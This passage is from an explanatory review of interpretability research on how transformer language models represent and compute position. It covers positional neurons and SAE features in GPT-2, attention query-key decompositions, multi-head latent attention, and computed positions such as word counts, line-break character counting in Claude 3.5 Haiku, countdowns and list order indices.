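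In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switched on and off over particular ranges of positions, with the same pattern in encyclopedia articles, maths problems and code. Together they covered all 2,048 positions, and none was redundant. Larger models had less clearly defined positional neurons. A model without any positional encoding also had positional neurons, but none switched on and off repeatedly. This fits the signals available from the causal mask, which change steadily through a text and do not oscillate.

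Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested whether such neurons recur across training runs. They compared the activity of every neuron over 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other models, but these included neurons that responded to absolute position, mostly in the first three layers. Training therefore produces positional neurons repeatedly, at least in this architecture. Both studies mainly establish when the neurons respond, and a correlation with position doesn't show which later heads, if any, depend on that response.

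### Dictionaries of features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE rewrites a model's vector as a weighted sum of directions, called features, from a large dictionary. It is trained to reproduce the vector accurately with only a few active features. If position and content are separate in the model, researchers would hope to find them in separate features.

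GPT-2's input layer is a good place to test whether position and content can be separated, because each vector there is known to be the sum of a token vector and a row of the position table. An informal study examined a dictionary of 24,576 features for this layer. For each feature, the researchers averaged its activity over all tokens at each position and took the highest average as its positional score. Only about 50 features scored highly, and hardly any of these also responded to particular tokens. The researchers expected a less clean division in later layers, where attention has mixed position and content.

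Each positional feature generally covers a range of neighbouring positions. Its input roughly follows a sine wave, but the SAE sets negative values to zero, and only one peak rises above zero within the 128 positions used in training. The first few positions have their own features, sometimes more than one each, because the table's early rows are further apart. Later rows are so similar that giving each its own feature would use capacity for little gain in accuracy.

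The SAE fails after position 128, where its reconstructions are worse than random vectors of similar length. Positional features respond to late positions as if they were much earlier ones, and token features respond to the wrong tokens. For example, a feature that should detect arrows also responds to the fragment "leep". GPT-2 itself handles these positions normally, so the fault is in the SAE, which wasn't trained on position embeddings beyond 128 and reconstructs them from the features it has. SAEs for Pythia, a family of RoPE models, don't seem to have this problem.

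The researchers also object to treating such a dictionary as an explanation, even where it works. A list of labels such as "positions 40 to 45" and "positions 46 to 52" describes each feature correctly but omits the shape of the curve they lie on. On a helix, an attention head can use the same rotation to look back five tokens from anywhere in the text. The labels don't show this, because the relation depends on how the feature vectors are placed. The number 50 may also reflect the dictionary more than GPT-2. The researchers predict that a larger dictionary would cut the same curve into more pieces. A similar problem arises when models represent the length of a line of text along a curve.

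### Why heads attend where they do

An SAE describes what the residual stream contains at one token. Attention compares two tokens, and dictionary methods have made less progress on this comparison. *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, calls understanding why models attend where they do the "core remaining problem" and presents its results as preliminary.

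Sparse autoencoders trained on the output of attention layers and multitoken transcoders can't separate position from content, even in principle. The autoencoders describe the information that arrives at a token after the heads have computed their attention patterns. Multitoken transcoders approximate a whole attention layer with features that move from token to token, but each feature moves according to a weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. This shows which patterns carry which information but doesn't explain the patterns themselves.

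When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each transcoder feature to a single attention head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They take this as evidence that a single attention function is often spread over several heads. If so, classifying heads one at a time as positional or symbolic may split up a function that several heads compute together.

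QK diagonalisation is an attempt to study attention patterns directly. One encoder turns a head's queries into features, and another does the same for its keys. The method multiplies each query feature only by the key feature with the same index, sums the products, and applies a softmax. Training pushes the result towards the head's real attention pattern.

The method has only partly worked so far. With single-number features, it matched real patterns closely only when too many features were active at once. About a thousand features, which related to induction, contributed nearly all of the useful results. Many were easy to interpret, such as one for repeated surnames. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that single-number features may be too simple, and they have moved on to features with several dimensions.

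Position may be part of the difficulty, although their experiments don't test this. For a pair of RoPE coordinates rotating at speed g, a purely positional score has the form

cos(g(i − j)) = cos(gi) cos(gj) + sin(gi) sin(gj)

Each product on the right has one factor from the query and one from the key, so even a single speed needs two features, both active at almost every token. A previous-token head combines many speeds, so describing its simple positional pattern takes many features that are nearly always on, which a sparse method penalizes.

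### Query-key features without position

Later work at Anthropic starts from features that an SAE has already found. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) writes the vectors of the query and key tokens each as a sum of features, plus a constant and an error. Multiplying out the attention score gives one term for every pair of features, and the largest terms suggest why the head attended to the key token.

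Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt". To predict "Sally", the model first has to record at the earlier "Sally" that the token before it was "Aunt". In the heads that do this, the largest terms pair a feature for first names in the query with a feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." in the key. Later heads use features for the name of an aunt or uncle to find "Sally" again. When the researchers suppressed these features in the keys of the most important heads, Claude predicted other typical aunts' names instead of "Sally".

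That intervention is good evidence that the content features matter, but the explanation of the first step is incomplete. If a text contains both "Aunt Sally" and "Mr. Jones", a match between names and titles would link "Jones" to "Aunt" as readily as to "Mr.", and only position can identify the right title. Kamath and colleagues say they "ignored the effect of positional information" and leave it for later. They also note that with rotary encodings, position affects the score from outside the residual stream, where their features can't capture it.

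They expect the basic approach to extend to such models, and the algebra supports this, at a price. Let u be the vector that a query feature contributes to a head's query, and v the vector that a key feature contributes to its key. With RoPE, their term in the score is

uᵀR^(j−i)v

The term has a different value at every distance. If u and v are aligned in a single pair of dimensions that turns by 0.1 radians per token, the term is at its maximum at distance zero, close to zero at 16 tokens and at its most negative at 31. The strength of a match between "first name" and "title" therefore varies with distance, and a researcher would have to inspect a curve for every pair of features. A rough summary may be enough for many pairs of features, particularly where the slowest rotations dominate, but a previous-token head depends on the curve's details.

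The softmax complicates the analysis further, because a high score attracts attention only if other tokens score lower. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those other tokens' scores, but they have no automatic way to identify which of the tokens matter.

Other recent methods also focus on content. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for small sets of directions in which queries and keys must align to produce a high attention score. The components they identify concern meaning and binding, the record of which items in a text belong together. They, too, say that researchers lack tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

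In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiply each feature's vector by the next layer's query and key matrices to measure how strongly it could affect each head. They point out that a feature can direct attention without corresponding to any recognisable word. RoPE rotates queries and keys without changing their length, so it wouldn't change the size of a feature's effect on them, but it would change which keys a query matches.

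A reader of earlier work on attention dictionaries suggested treating position separately from the start. The first check would be to calculate the percentage of each feature's activity that position explains. Values near 0% or 100% would indicate clean separation, and values in between would mean that features mix position and content. A more ambitious step would be to run the model twice on the same text, shifting the position indices by a different random amount each time, then train an encoder on the queries and keys of one run to predict those of the other. Since the runs share only the words, the encoder should learn to discard position. A separate term for distance would then restore the positional part.

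The suggestion came without an experiment, and how well it would work probably depends on the encoding. Shifting all the indices in a RoPE model leaves every distance, and therefore every attention score, unchanged, so the two runs have the same content. Sinha and colleagues found that a shift alters the attention in every layer of GPT-2, so there the runs would differ in more than position. Even in a RoPE model, the encoder would keep some positional information, because signals from the causal mask depend on how many tokens come before, which a shift of the indices doesn't change.

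### Models built to keep them apart

Another approach is to study a model whose design already separates position from content. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied models with at most two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. They added sinusoidal position vectors only when computing each layer's queries and keys, not to the values or the residual stream. The four-term expansion therefore works in every layer of these models, and the researcher knows the position part in advance.

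Elhage and colleagues point out that keeping position vectors out of the residual stream prevents heads from copying them between tokens and using them like addresses in a computer's memory. GPT-2's position table allows such mechanisms. For instance, one head could record at a word where that word appeared earlier, and a later head could attend to the position after that. Even without position vectors, the stream still carries some positional information, since the first layer's outputs depend on the order of the words and on the number of tokens each head can see.

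Multi-head latent attention (MLA), the DeepSeek design that Gu and colleagues tested on small tasks, brings a similar division into large models. Each token's stream vector x is compressed into a short vector c, from which all the heads form their values and the unrotated part of their keys. The rotated part of each key comes directly from x. The score, apart from scaling, is

score(i, j) = qᵢ·kⱼ + (Rⁱrᵢ)·(Rʲsⱼ)

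where q and k are the unrotated parts of the query and key, and r and s are the parts that RoPE rotates.

In *Through the Bottleneck* (July 2026), S, Sojitra and Chauhan examined what the compressed vector c contains. They trained an MLA model with 114 million parameters, 24 layers and 128 numbers in each c, and finished its training on simple children's stories. They then trained linear probes on c and on the full stream, with the following accuracies at layer 12:

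| What the probe predicts | From c | From the full stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the token is a character in the story | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| The token itself | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Position, in 16 ranges | 21.7% | 37.2% |

Across the layers tested, probes on c identified the range of positions 13% to 22% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. S and colleagues describe these results as near chance and conclude that c represents only content and that the model has learned to discard position from it.

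Their figures support a weaker conclusion. At layer 12, the probe on c was right more than three times as often as guessing, and its margin over chance was half that of the probe on the full stream. Compressing 512 numbers into 128 would probably lose some information anyway, and the probe for the token itself also lost accuracy. RoPE adds no position vectors to the stream, so there was less positional information to discard. They acknowledge that a linear probe could miss positional information that c encodes nonlinearly.

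The rotated path also carries content. Its keys are computed from x, which contains the token and its context, so the second term of the score can depend on any mixture of content and distance. MLA separates the rotated path from the unrotated one, but only measurements can show whether the model uses the rotated path mainly for position.

Several of the study's other results are correlational. To find the layers where c matters most, S and colleagues added noise to the second, third and fourth tokens of a text. They measured how much c changed in each layer and multiplied the change by the fall in the probability of the correct next word. Layer 15 scored highest. But they never put the original c back into the noisy run to see whether the prediction recovered, so the score shows only that c changed a lot in that layer when predictions got worse. The fall in probability is also a single number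 for the whole model, so it can't distinguish between layers.

They also found all five of the model's induction heads in layer 12 and suggest that the shared vector c causes this clustering. These findings come from one training run, with no ordinary attention model of the same size and training for comparison. They acknowledge these limits and present the study as a starting point.

MLA makes a more direct experiment easy. The two terms of the score are added together, so one could delete the rotated term in a single head and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The model's strongest previous-token head gives 97% of its attention to the preceding token, but S and colleagues didn't test whether that pattern depends on the rotated term.

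## Positions the model computes for itself: words, lines and list items

Deleting the rotated term would show whether a head relies on the distance between tokens. But many useful positions can't be measured in tokens, because tokenizers split words unevenly. GPT-2's tokenizer cuts "alpaca" into three pieces and keeps "sick" and "help" whole. The table gives three positions for each token of one short sentence.

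| | The | sick | al | p | aca | needs | help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Word index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Characters so far | 3 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 15 | 21 | 26 |

If the animal's name is replaced with "dog", "needs" moves from token 5 to token 3, but it is still word 3. To attend from "needs" to the start of the previous word, a head must look back three tokens in the original sentence but only one in the new sentence, so no fixed distance works for both. A positional encoding supplies only the token positions in the first row of the table. The model has to compute the other two rows from the text, along with positions such as the number of the current sentence or of a row in a table it is reading.

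### Counting words

In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Nanda spent a few hours informally testing whether the smallest GPT-2 keeps track of the word index. Each prompt began with the same 19 or so tokens of ordinary text, followed by seven random English words of one to three tokens each. Nanda trained a probe to predict each word's position among the seven from the residual stream after layer 3 at the word's last token, then tested it on prompts with different words.

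Such a probe can partly predict a word's position in the list from the token index alone. A word that ends three tokens into the list is the first word in 56% of cases, the second in 38% and the third in 6%. Nanda therefore compared the probe's predictions at the same token index, and they still clearly favoured the correct position. The effect was strong for the first few words and much weaker for later ones. Nanda gives no overall accuracy.

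A probe can still use a shortcut when the token index is held fixed. In these prompts, the first token of each word begins with a space, so a word's last token begins with a space only if the word is a single token. The list's third token can end the first word only if that word is three tokens long, so a third token that begins with a space can't end the first word. A probe that used only the token index and the space could be right 75% of the time at the third token, compared with 56% for the index alone. Nanda acknowledges both confounds and suggests repeating the test with prompts that balance token position.

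Nanda also has a guess about how a model might count words. Suppose a head gives a score of 3 to the full stop or line break before the words, a score of 1 to each token that begins with a space, and no attention to anything else. If its values copy only the signal for a space, its output after n words is proportional to

n·e / (e³ + n·e) = n / (n + 7.4)

This rises by 0.09 between the first word and the second, by 0.04 between the sixth and the seventh, and by only 0.01 between the twentieth and the twenty-first. Like the 1/t signal from the causal mask, it changes less the further it gets from its starting point, which would explain why the probe did worse on later words. But the count restarts with each new sentence, so on this account a model might represent a position as "third word of the fifth sentence" but not as "word 98".

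Nanda ran no intervention, so it is still unknown whether GPT-2 uses the word index. One test would be to remove the probe's directions from the residual stream and check whether any head that attends to the previous word stops doing so.

### Counting characters in a line

Researchers at Anthropic have traced most of how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes and uses another position, the number of characters so far in a line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how the model breaks lines in fixed-width text, such as old emails and court rulings. The model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, subtract the count from the width, and compare the remainder with the length of the next word. The input contains none of these numbers. The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones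 at widths of 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude predicted the breaks with high probability.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 vectors (counting layers from zero) for each character count from 1 to 150, and the averages followed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of the curve's variance, and in the first three it resembled a helix, much like GPT-2's position table. A linear probe after layer 1 still explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count, so a good linear fit does not show that the model keeps the count along one direction.

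Ten features from a sparse dictionary cover the same curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen further along the line. Dictionaries of different sizes gave features with similar ranges, although some features also split by line width. The researchers who studied GPT-2's positional features had expected a larger dictionary to divide their curve into more pieces, which mostly didn't happen here.

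Two interventions show that Claude uses the curve. Deleting its dimensions from one early layer greatly increased the model's error when the next token was a line break, but had little effect on other tokens. This makes general damage an unlikely explanation. The other intervention changed the count itself. In the main example, the line limit is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so Claude predicts a line break. The researchers replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the average for another count, c:

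new vector = old vector − μ₄₂ + μ_c

The researchers inserted the averages at the last two tokens in three early layers. Replacing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether Claude broke the line. This is stronger evidence than the deletion because the theory predicts which way the output should change, and the inserted averages come from ordinary text.

### Comparing the count with the line width

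Claude stores the width of a line at the line break that ends it, again along a curve. Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the two curves. If u(i) is the vector for a count of i characters, w(k) the vector for a width of k, and A the head's combined query and key matrix, then

u(i)ᵀA w(k) is largest when k = i + ε

where ε is a small offset. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is ε characters short of the limit, whatever the limit is. This is the same trick as in the hand-built previous-token head, which finds its target by rotating one position vector onto another, but here the positions are character counts. It wouldn't work if the counts lay on a straight line, for the same reason that the rows of a position table have to curve.

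One boundary head can't estimate the number of remaining characters by itself. The first gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, so Claude uses about three heads with different offsets, and their summed output distinguishes counts across the whole range. Gurnee and colleagues repeated both interventions on this estimate and got similar results.

In its late layers, Claude represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen other token 91% of the time. The remaining errors come partly from Claude's uncertainty about the next word.

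### How Claude builds the count

The vectors for individual tokens reflect their length in characters, and attention heads in the first two layers approximately add up these lengths. One head in layer 0 attends to the last line break for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. While it attends to the line break, it writes a low count, based on an average of about four characters per token. Later it writes a higher count, corrected if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average. Other heads switch at different points. Five heads in layer 0 together explained 93% of the variance in the character count, and eleven heads from the first two layers explained 97%.

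The token index probably enters the calculation at the switch, because a head needs a signal of how far back the line break is to stop attending to it after four tokens. Gurnee and colleagues measure the switch but don't trace it to Claude's positional encoding, so their account of how Claude writes the count depends on token distance without explaining how the head gets it.

The researchers used this mechanism to make a prediction about errors. Some of the counting heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark the start of a section in records of changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" example divided these heads' attention between it and the line break, and disrupted Claude's prediction of a new line. The researchers then tried 180 pairs of characters, most of which reduced the probability of a line break only moderately from 0.79. The few that reduced it sharply were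 mainly code symbols or delimiters, and pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to reduce it more.

Gurnee and colleagues still don't know how Claude combines the widths of several earlier lines, allows for uncertainty in its count, or handles a next word made of several tokens.

### Line breaking in open models

Claude's weights aren't public, so other researchers have looked for the same curve in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) measured how well several model families predicted line breaks in 1,000 documents with a 150-character line limit. It also measured how well a linear probe could recover the character count at the best layer.

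| Model | Line breaks predicted | Variance in the count explained by the probe | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 87% | 11 |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 72% | 6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 85% | 5 |
| GPT-2 family | 12.3% to 19.7% | 36% (one model) | 6 |

GPT-2 XL is several times larger than Pythia 410M but did far worse, and T-Tech suspects that training data matters more than size. The count was harder to recover than in Claude, and the best layer for recovering it was never one of the first two. In the models that did well, the average vectors still formed a smooth curve that lay almost entirely in three or four dimensions.

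The replication is correlational, and it uses only one line width. When every line has a limit of 150 characters, the number of characters remaining is always 150 minus the number so far. Probing therefore can't show which of the two the model represents, and a curve for one would also look like a curve for the other. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the width.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, added interventions on Llama 3.1 8B. They also fitted the curve to lines with a 150-character limit, and the count was again easiest to recover at layer 5. Removing the curve's three main dimensions made the model's line breaks much less accurate at every width tested, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. This comparison is weak because three random directions out of 4,096 carry very little of the residual stream,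 but the result supports the view that Llama depends on something in the curve's main dimensions.

Todd and colleagues then tested whether a neater helix would make the model better at placing line breaks. The original model missed the right place by 13.5 characters on average. They fine-tuned one copy to bring its vectors closer to an ideal helix, without training it on line breaks, and the average error fell to 7.3 characters. Ordinary fine-tuning on line breaks reduced the error to 4.6 characters but made the helix only slightly neater.

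When the researchers copied the improved helix coordinates from either model back into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so the rough shape of the original helix was not the main cause of that model's mistakes. Training towards a helix must have improved something outside those three dimensions, and copying a larger set of dimensions recovered much of the gain. A helix may be necessary for the count without containing everything that later layers need.

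### One countdown for several units

A model can also count towards a requested length. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct requests such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". The model stores the requested length at the token "-word". When the researchers replaced the vector there with one from a request for a shorter sentence, the model became much more likely to produce the final word at the shorter length. The replacement worked from about layer 4 to layer 18 and had almost no effect in later layers, so the model must read the length by layer 18. Three heads in that layer read it, and their combined output grows as the end of the sentence approaches.

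The same heads are active when the prompt doesn't specify a length. In one test, the model had to continue a third random string after two strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the vectors at the closing marks of the first two strings with vectors from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then usually ended the third string near the shorter length. The vectors at the closing marks therefore encode the expected string length, much as those at Claude's line breaks encode the line width.

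In this model too, the keys for target lengths and the queries for current positions lie on curves. In two of the three heads, a query is most similar to the key whose length equals the current position, while the third head is offset towards longer lengths. Dunefsky and colleagues take this as evidence that different models learn the same mechanism. The resemblance is strong, but the comparison of curves is observational. Two of the three researchers also worked on the line-breaking study, so their work isn't an independent replication.

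They then searched ordinary text for places where the heads' output resembled the last stage of a countdown. These included the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. The researchers picked these examples by hand and did not intervene on them, so the examples show where the heads are active but not that the model needs them there.

### Remembering where a name stood

A computed position can also be a pointer that one head writes and another uses to locate a token. In the "Mary and John" sentence, GPT-2 has to avoid repeating "John" as the person who gets the drink. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found four heads that steer later name-copying heads away from that name. These heads attend to the second "John" and send two signals to the last token, one identifying the name to avoid and the other identifying the position where it first appeared.

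Wang and colleagues separated the signals by making sentences in which one was reversed and the other unchanged. Both signals affected the name-copying heads, but the position signal had the larger effect. Together they accounted for all of the average difference between the attention these heads gave to "Mary" and to the first "John".

The researchers traced the position signal to earlier heads that detect the repeated name. They replaced these heads' output with their output on sentences with a different position signal. GPT-2's preference for "Mary" over "John" then fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by replacing the four later heads' output directly. Using output from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place caused less than 8% of that drop. The earlier heads therefore mainly pass on the name's position.

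The signal might encode a token index, since GPT-2 has a position table and a head could copy part of a row. Wang and colleagues say they didn't check for such copying. Nanda reports Variengien's observation that the signal still works when moved between sentence patterns in which the names have different token indices. Nanda gives no figures for this transfer, but it suggests that the signal instead encodes order, as in "the first name" or "the second name". Nanda notes that this would be an efficient code, because choosing between two places takes one bit, while choosing among a thousand names takes about ten.

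### Finding items in a list

Larger models also use references to both a place and a name when they answer questions about lists. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model could find that "pie" is in the second pair and then retrieve the person from that pair. Several research groups have found evidence of such an order index. According to *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), Feng and Steinhardt tested it only with two or three groups of items. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui found it with seven groups, but there it predicted the models' behaviour poorly.

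Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed a swap in which three possible mechanisms give different answers. The original prompt lists Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second prompt lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers take the vector at the last token of the second prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer, and put it into the original run. The model should then answer "jam" if the vector means "second pair", "ale" if it means "the item that goes with Ann", and "pie" if it points directly to the word "pie".

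All three effects occurred in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, the order index largely determined the answer at the beginning and end, but in the middle it predicted the model's answer only about 20% of the time. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, so the index was still present but imprecise. The toy index models also did worst in the middle, though perhaps for a different reason.

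The causal mask helps explain why a direct pointer is useful. In "Tim loves tea", the token "Tim" can't receive information about "tea", which comes later. When the question is "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't search the names for one that carries a record of "tea", so it first has to get a pointer to "Tim" from somewhere else. To check that this pointer isn't just the answer itself, the researchers swapped in a vector from a second prompt whose answer, "cod", was absent from the original. The model did not output "cod" when they made the swap at the usual layer, but it did when they made it one layer later, after retrieval.

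Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three effects in a formula for the score of the item in group i:

score(i) = a·N(i; p, σ²) + b·[i = l] + c·[i = r]

Here p is the group that the order index indicates, l is the group that contains the name in the question, and r is the group that the direct pointer indicates. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on p. Each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weights a, b and c come from fitting the formula to the model's outputs, and b and c vary with the group.

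On one task in Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the order index, the similarity fell to about 0.67. An exact order index alone scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability. These scores are for probabilities averaged over 150 swaps for each combination of p, l and r, and individual answers would be harder to predict.

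The experiment shows that models use an order signal, but the main design doesn't fully establish whether that signal tracks a group's place in the list or its token index. Both prompts follow the same template, so their second groups have nearly the same token indices. Swapping vectors between prompts with different amounts of text before each group would separate the two possibilities, much like the transfer between sentence patterns that Nanda describes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also added filler sentences between the groups. The pattern stayed much the same with smaller amounts of filler, but with 10,000 tokens, the positional signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

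### What the supplied encoding leaves out

A complete account of how Claude's heads respond to token distance would help explain when a counting head stops attending to the line break, but it wouldn't show that the tokens carry their own lengths or that another head compares the total with the line width. Replacing a short word with a longer one that is also a single token changes the character count but no token index. If a word is split into more tokens, the index of every later token shifts while the word count stays the same. The supplied encoding is the same in each case, so the differences must come from what the model does with the text.

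Computed positions are also harder to study than the token index because researchers don't know in advance what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues began their line-breaking study with probes and swaps but made little progress. They had trained probes for quantities that Claude doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width, and hadn't expected to find the width only at line breaks. They found the right variables by using sparse features. They later found similar curves for the row and column numbers of tables, but haven't yet tested whether Claude uses those curves.
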